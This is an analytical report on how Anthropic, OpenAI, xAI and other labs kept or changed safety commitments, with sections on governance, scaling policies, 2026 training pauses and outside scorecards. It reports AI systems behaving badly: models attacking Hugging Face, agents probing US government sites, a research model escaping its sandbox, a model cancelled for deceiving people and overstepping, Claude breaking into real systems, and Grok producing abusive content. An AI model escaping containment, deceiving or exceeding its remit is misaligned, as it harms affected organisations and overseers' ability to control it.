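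Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 10% of the company for all seven combined. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use the share that carries those votes, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

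One argument for Class F, the founders' supervoting shares, is that the founders keep only about 2% of the company between them, so they have less to lose by delaying a profitable model than outside investors, who might sue. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that without Class F, seven people with small, equal stakes would have had little say once the public could buy shares.

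But the Trust was supposed to provide a check that did not depend on trusting the founders. Employees now hold Class E shares with votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff did something similar to their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has in effect written that power into its share structure. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees also have no role under the filing in daily management or setting strategy. Because the Trust's control exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules, Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, can sit on the committee that nominates directors, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* noted.

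The choice of trustees has drawn criticism too. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thought they looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can hire experts, and people from outside the field may be less likely to share its blind spots. Still, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation, and nobody on Anthropic's Trust has a comparable background.

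### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's principles faced their hardest test so far in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum over a $200 million contract, as the blog thesythesis.ai recounted in *The Filing*. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

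The government has a serious argument. Elected officials and the laws they pass are supposed to decide how a country fights, and a private company that can veto lawful uses of a weapon, or change how it works, has power that nobody voted to give it. Anthropic could answer that it was free not to sell, as any supplier is, and that the Pentagon could have declined its terms and bought from someone else instead of punishing it.

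The courts have split over the designation. On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's claim that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

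The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, less than half of 1% of the $47 billion a year it was bringing in by June. The designation was a bigger threat, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might also have to avoid Claude. Anthropic couldn't have known in February that its business would keep growing so fast, so it was taking a real risk for a stated principle. Critics who oppose all military work are right that the two limits were narrow, but the Pentagon still wouldn't accept them.

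thesythesis.ai argued that the Pentagon had "captured the mission" before Wall Street had a chance. That goes too far, since Anthropic didn't give in. But no class of shares protects a company from its own government, and the Trust exists to resist shareholders.

Rivals did not follow Anthropic's example. Two months after the ultimatum, Google signed its own Pentagon deal without a right of veto. Anthropic's stand encouraged hundreds of Google employees to protest, so it had some influence inside rival labs, but not enough to change what those labs signed. Under the race-to-the-top argument, customers should reward the careful lab, but the Pentagon punished Anthropic and gave the work to its competitors.

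### Verdicts

- Avoiding safety research that speeds up dangerous deployment (2023): too vague to judge. Anthropic promised to make "every effort", and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without it.
- Acting as though alignment might be unsolvable (2023): too vague to judge, because Anthropic never specified what it would do differently or what evidence would settle the question.
- Not releasing models that push the frontier (recalled from 2022): too vague to judge, since nobody has produced the exact words. If Amodei promised what Branwen remembers, Anthropic broke the promise in March 2024.
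- A race to the top: too vague to judge as a whole. Rivals copied safety frameworks, with governments urging them on, and did not copy Anthropic's limits on military use.
- A Trust that elects most of the board (2023): kept, though the Trust then left one of its seats empty for months. It has never publicly opposed the founders, so its independence remains unproven.
- No use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (2026): kept in the negotiations, at the cost of the Pentagon's business.

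## Promises to stop: Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness rules

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind them, and OpenAI made a similar promise three months later. A lab that hopes to start a "race to the top" needs such a promise, because without one its rivals can copy only its effort to build more capable models. Anthropic withdrew most of its pledge in February 2026, and that summer OpenAI had to decide whether to keep its own.

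### How Anthropic's 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The policy covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by what they could do. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human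 help.

Each level required containment measures, mainly security against theft, before Anthropic trained a model of that level, and deployment measures before anyone used it. For ASL-3, the model would have to give no seriously useful help to world-class experts who attacked it for many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject.

A model can become more capable during training than its makers expect, so Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. It also aimed to make the tests cautious enough to leave a sixfold buffer. Suppose warning signs first appear in tests at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. A model tested at 99 units would show no warning signs, but they would appear in its next test, by 396 units, still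 well short of 600.

After a warning, Anthropic was to follow these steps:

1. If the next level's containment measures were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write better tests and update the policy before resuming.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, it would not resume until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
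5. If the model had already passed the next level, it would lock down the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government's call for such policies, described the pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

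Anthropic might loosen the rules after consulting governments, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not count. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

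### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's promise is in its Preparedness Framework, which it simplified in April 2025. The 2025 version tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that could open up new routes to severe harm is rated "Critical" and requires safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further protections.

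Both labs rate their own models. In 2025, OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so. Anthropic adopted a broader version of the same reasoning ten months later.

### The stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but it couldn't rule that out. An October 2024 revision to its scaling policy required the safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was far from a dangerous threshold, instead of letting it wait for a test to show that the model had crossed it.

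The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for help with such weapons. Anthropic exempted some trusted users from the classifiers, paid outsiders who found ways round them, and tightened the security of the model's weights. It later said that one of the policy's successes was forcing the company to do this kind of work. That seems right, since classifiers use computing power and can block harmless questions, so a company with no deadline might easily have put them off.

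But Anthropic had also been loosening the requirements. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records two changes from the weeks before the release. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each new level before reaching the one below it, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, though it added some higher thresholds in the same revision. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state.

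Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that weapons makers were more likely to get help through a trick that defeated the classifiers for everyone than through an employee stealing the weights. The argument is sensible, but a lab will seldom miss a standard that it can change a week before having to meet it.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest, but in the changelog it more bluntly called version 3 "a comprehensive rewrite".

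| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards lag behind a model | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Rivals' dangerous models | No excuse | Anthropic may cite them to justify going ahead, if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific lists, written one level ahead | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
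| Testing | Every three months and every fourfold increase in effective compute | No fixed interval for tests |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances so that Anthropic can afford one | No equivalent |
| Reporting | Publish test results where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside checks | None required for the company's overall judgement of risk | Outside review of some Risk Reports, and a yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures |

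Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends, for example, that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

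The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

- If its nearest rival is two years behind, Anthropic has promised to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if the rival catches up.
- If the only rival close behind will have such a model in May and has excellent safeguards, Anthropic has promised to match those safeguards and to delay if it has to.
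- If the rival due in May has poor safeguards, Anthropic has not promised to delay at all.

Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to match other companies' safeguards only if there is strong evidence that all competitors near the same level have good ones, so one careless company is enough to release it from the promise. The policy therefore requires the least in a close race against a careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

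Anthropic offers more information in place of the pause. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for threats. These goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic has promised to grade its progress in public. It must also explain in Risk Reports how dangerous it thinks its models are and why the benefits justify the risks. If a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, Anthropic must say so, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. This is more candid than the old policy, under which Anthropic could meet every requirement without estimating the overall risk.

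Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by 8 July, when it reached version 3.4. No law prevented these revisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* noted that frameworks like Anthropic's had become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them decide whether to include a promise to stop.

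### Kaplan's reasons and the critics' answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and co-founder, explained the change to TIME. He said that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping model training, and that one-sided commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead.

Version 3 states the argument more fully. The danger to society depends on every lab's models. If a careful lab pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer study the most advanced models or influence governments, so a pause could leave the world less safe. This is nearly the same argument Anthropic gave for its existence in 2021, and anyone who accepted it then will find it hard to dismiss now.

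Critics answered that a pledge to stop is not a real promise if competition can void it, because people only need such a pledge when rivals are close and stopping is hard. Competition was also foreseeable, since Anthropic was already behind OpenAI when it made the pledge in 2023 and had specifically ruled out, in a footnote, using rivals' behaviour as an excuse. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of version 3, told TIME he feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

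Kaplan may be right about what a sensible lab should do, but the critics are right that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. For more than two years it had made that promise to staff, customers and governments, and let them treat it as a reason to trust the company. Anthropic could have kept the pause and added a narrow exception for a reckless rival that was actually pulling ahead. Instead it gave up the general rule to prepare for a situation that it said "has not yet arisen".

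A conditional promise still has some value. If several labs made the same one and could check on each other, each would have a reason to stay careful, because carelessness would free the others from their promises. But labs can't currently check on each other, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

### How well the Risk Reports stand up

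If Risk Reports are to replace a pause, outsiders need to be able to tell when a report is wrong. METR has tried to do this several times. It has a stake because, under its former name, ARC Evals, it helped Anthropic design the 2023 policy. METR (2026) concluded in May that the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support its finding of low risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

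The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it was wrong about that.

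Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

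This agreement should worry Anthropic more than it reassures anyone else. An argument that relies on what models can't do gets weaker as each new model becomes more capable, and METR was not convinced that the other layers could replace it. Anthropic did allow for this in Version 3, where it wrote that a developer's case might at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" but would need better evidence later.

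The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, which makes it a weak substitute for a rule specifying when to stop. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, so the veto probably did not affect what they published.

METR had much better access for its next two reports, published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows readers only part of the basis for such judgements, because Anthropic redacted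 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause and investigate after a warning for which it had no safeguards ready. The thresholds have changed too much since then to say that the old rules would have stopped the July models. Still, METR thought a warning might have been due less than five months after Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, so the promise may soon have applied.

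### What the labs stopped in 2026

In July 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case what else could resume. These restrictions were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run.

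On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical for cybersecurity. It told Axios that it was pausing parts of its work on the model but would eventually release it. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to say publicly that it was holding back a model because of its hacking abilities. By 18 August some training and testing of Astra met OpenAI's new security requirements and was continuing, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

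OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra less than seven weeks after the August finding. In the safety documentation, OpenAI (2026) described the model as its first to reach the Critical level and the most capable it had broadly deployed. Ordinary paying customers get a version that refuses to write working exploits, and OpenAI reserves the full version for vetted institutions.

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, AP). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the pause to a separate failure on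 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the environment's network filtering. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, saying it would do so only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also said it expected to have to pause again.

Three days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, wrote that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said its results on alignment tests were poor. Compared with earlier models, it deceived people more readily and was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Moon (2026),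 in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a similar account in The New York Times.

Anthropic slowed some releases but announced no comparable pause in training. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. That is hard to accept given Anthropic's own record. On 30 July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in August it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. That makes Claude's behaviour easier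 to excuse, but Anthropic still took about seven months to notice the January break-in.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Version 3 of its scaling policy, from February, would not have required a pause, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

### Pauses the rules required and pauses OpenAI chose

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Did its framework require this? |
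|---|---|---|
| Frontier models with code or internet tools in research clusters (July) | Briefly for some work, longer for the rest | No, OpenAI chose it after the Hugging Face attack |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Probably not |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Probably not |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security standard (August) | Until it met the standard | Yes |
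| Training of its latest models (25 September) | No end date announced | No, OpenAI chose it after further incidents |
| Launch of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Cancelled | Apparently not |

The two-week pause is the hardest to classify. Its dates don't fit well with OpenAI acting under its framework, although Fortune reported it alongside the Critical finding and the promise to pause that went with it. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had already paused. If the two weeks were over by then, they began no later than 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI may have suspected the result earlier, but it said it paused to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

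OpenAI also seems to have cancelled the launch by choice, since its ratings measure dangerous capabilities and the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was dishonesty. OpenAI could argue that a deceptive model with Critical hacking skills would have failed the framework's safeguard requirements anyway, but Jain reportedly explained the decision in terms of alignment scores.

OpenAI's rules therefore clearly explain only one of the six decisions. The other five depended on executives who were alarmed, under public pressure, or both. This speaks well of their judgement in 2026, and OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But a lab that stops voluntarily may not do so next time. Jackson gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the cancellation but argued that no private company should decide alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product. For now,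 no one else will make that decision. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, but President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The pauses are also relevant to Kaplan's argument. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training while its rivals kept going, and weeks later it released the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A lab can evidently survive a short one-sided pause. It might not survive a pause of a year, and the 2023 policy could have required one that long, because Anthropic would have had to wait for safeguards that nobody had invented yet.

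OpenAI also plans to extend its Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version specifies which incidents or alignment scores require halting a training run, some decisions that were voluntary in 2026 would become obligations.

### Verdicts

- Anthropic's promise to pause when safeguards lag (2023): rewritten before it was tested. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but it had told readers in 2023 to expect mostly incremental updates.
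- Anthropic's promise of ASL-3 safeguards for models that might need them (2023): kept in May 2025, under a security standard it had narrowed the week before.
- Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model (2023): rewritten before it was tested, seven weeks before the release of Claude Opus 4.
- Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals are careful (2026): not yet tested, as far as outsiders can tell.
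- Anthropic's promise of regular Risk Reports (2026): kept so far. METR found serious weaknesses in both reports, but it could do so only because Anthropic wrote them and let METR see more than the public did.
- OpenAI's promise to pause development of a Critical model until it has safeguards (2023): kept, on OpenAI's own account. It held back Astra work that fell short of its new security standard, though it wrote that standard itself in the same weeks and no outsider has confirmed that the standard was high enough.

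## The shared pledges of 2023 and 2024, and how outsiders scored them

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own stopping rules, but they also made safety promises jointly with competitors, first to the White House in July 2023 and then to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Because many companies made the same promises, outsiders could compare how well each had kept them.

### What the companies signed

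On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House. The government's fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has the companies promising to:

1. test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
2. share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers
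3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
4. help outsiders find and report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made something
6. report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

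The companies agreed to start "immediately", and the promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The fact sheet set no deadlines. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI did not sign.

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The initial signatories were nine of the White House signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), along with G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later.

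According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a framework had to define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached it. If no safeguards could keep the risk below that threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company also had to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders helped to assess its models.

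This sounds stricter than most promises the labs have made alone, but each company chose its own thresholds. The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its general promise to pause. It is debatable whether that clause covers Anthropic's change, since a company can change how it keeps risks below a threshold and still be bound by its promise not to exceed it.

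### Scoring the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For instance, the promise to protect model weights became three questions about cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 signatories. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

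The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and model cards (documents describing how a company built and tested a model). They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

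Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because its table gives Palantir full marks while its text gives the company zero. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure, so they don't show that the companies left their weights unguarded. Only the sixth commitment required companies to disclose anything to the public. Suppose two companies both keep their weights on isolated computers and vet everyone with access. If one describes this in a blog post and the other keeps quiet to avoid helping thieves, the first earns points and the second gets zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they found that at least one company had satisfied each of the three questions, so some disclosure is possible.

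The method can also be generous, so OpenAI's score of 83%, the highest of any company, doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking because they don't make models that generate images or audio. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got its score at the end of the year in which it closed its Superalignment team. The researchers denied it the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but that was only one point in 30.

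The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) addresses the harder question of whether companies' safety practices are good enough. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

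The graders were the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng; Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
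| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The first edition, in 2024, graded only six companies. Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have therefore improved since, though the indicators have also changed. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

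OpenAI also slipped from C+ to C, but the drop may not mean much. The institute appears to round grades down, and OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic, with 2.66, narrowly missed the 2.7 needed for a B-.

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All four companies had promised in Seoul not to exceed their thresholds, so the finding bears on that pledge too. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

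Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. Mistral's first point is a fair objection to grading a downloadable model on its built-in safeguards, but Alibaba and Z.ai also release such models, and both scored better than Mistral on current harms. The objection also doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety framework 16 months after the Seoul deadline.

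Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of the graders share its concerns. Some indicators reflect those views. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a lab that tests its models carefully could still lose marks for opposing a ban. Another indicator gives companies marks for completing the institute's own survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer.

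These choices probably affect the grades more than the ranking. Wang and colleagues used a much more mechanical method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. But the agreement is less reassuring because both projects relied heavily on what companies said about themselves, and the Future of Life Institute says it could not verify individual claims.

### xAI's promises and record

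When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", according to Fortune (2023). CMSWire reported his reasoning that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. But a superintelligence could find humanity interesting and still treat it badly, just as biologists find mice interesting and breed them for experiments. Musk's claim is about superintelligence, so the behaviour of xAI's chatbot, Grok, can't settle it. Grok's record is better evidence of how carefully xAI has handled the AI it already has.

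xAI signed the Seoul commitments, but by the February 2025 deadline it had published only a draft framework, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. It gave itself until 10 May to finish and missed that date too, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. Both articles credited the Midas Project, one of the watchdogs behind *The OpenAI Files*, with noticing. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still described the framework as a draft in July. That month xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a new model, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

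Also in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, including praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. If that is right, the fault lay in how xAI had set up Grok rather than in the underlying model.

In January 2026 people used Grok to create sexualised images of real women and children. *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (OECD, 2026) puts the total at over a million, though the figure comes from an AI-generated summary. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by February half of xAI's founding team had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led its research and safety work.

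Two anonymous former employees spoke to The Verge about safety at xAI. One called safety a "dead org" there. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Devin Kim, a former engineer, has since made a similar complaint in a lawsuit. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

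Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He responded to the charge that xAI had dismantled its safety team by saying, "Everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone’s job is safety*, 2026). A company can spread safety work across its teams, and OpenAI defended closing its Superalignment team in much the same way. But xAI's safety work, however it was organized, did not stop its image tool from undressing children.

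xAI has a better answer in its recent documents. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says that it tests models throughout development and publishes a detailed model card for each frontier model. By the end of 2025 it had also replaced the draft framework. The latest version, which xAI (2026) dated 30 June, promises a full assessment of severe risks at least once a year. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index by then. In the material it gave its graders, they found nothing that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release, and that connection was what xAI had promised in Seoul.

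### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as better than its rivals by "meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. On 2 April it told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said that the model was an "experimental" release and that Google would publish a report when it launched the final version. By then, TIME reported, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

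Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added detailed test results and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

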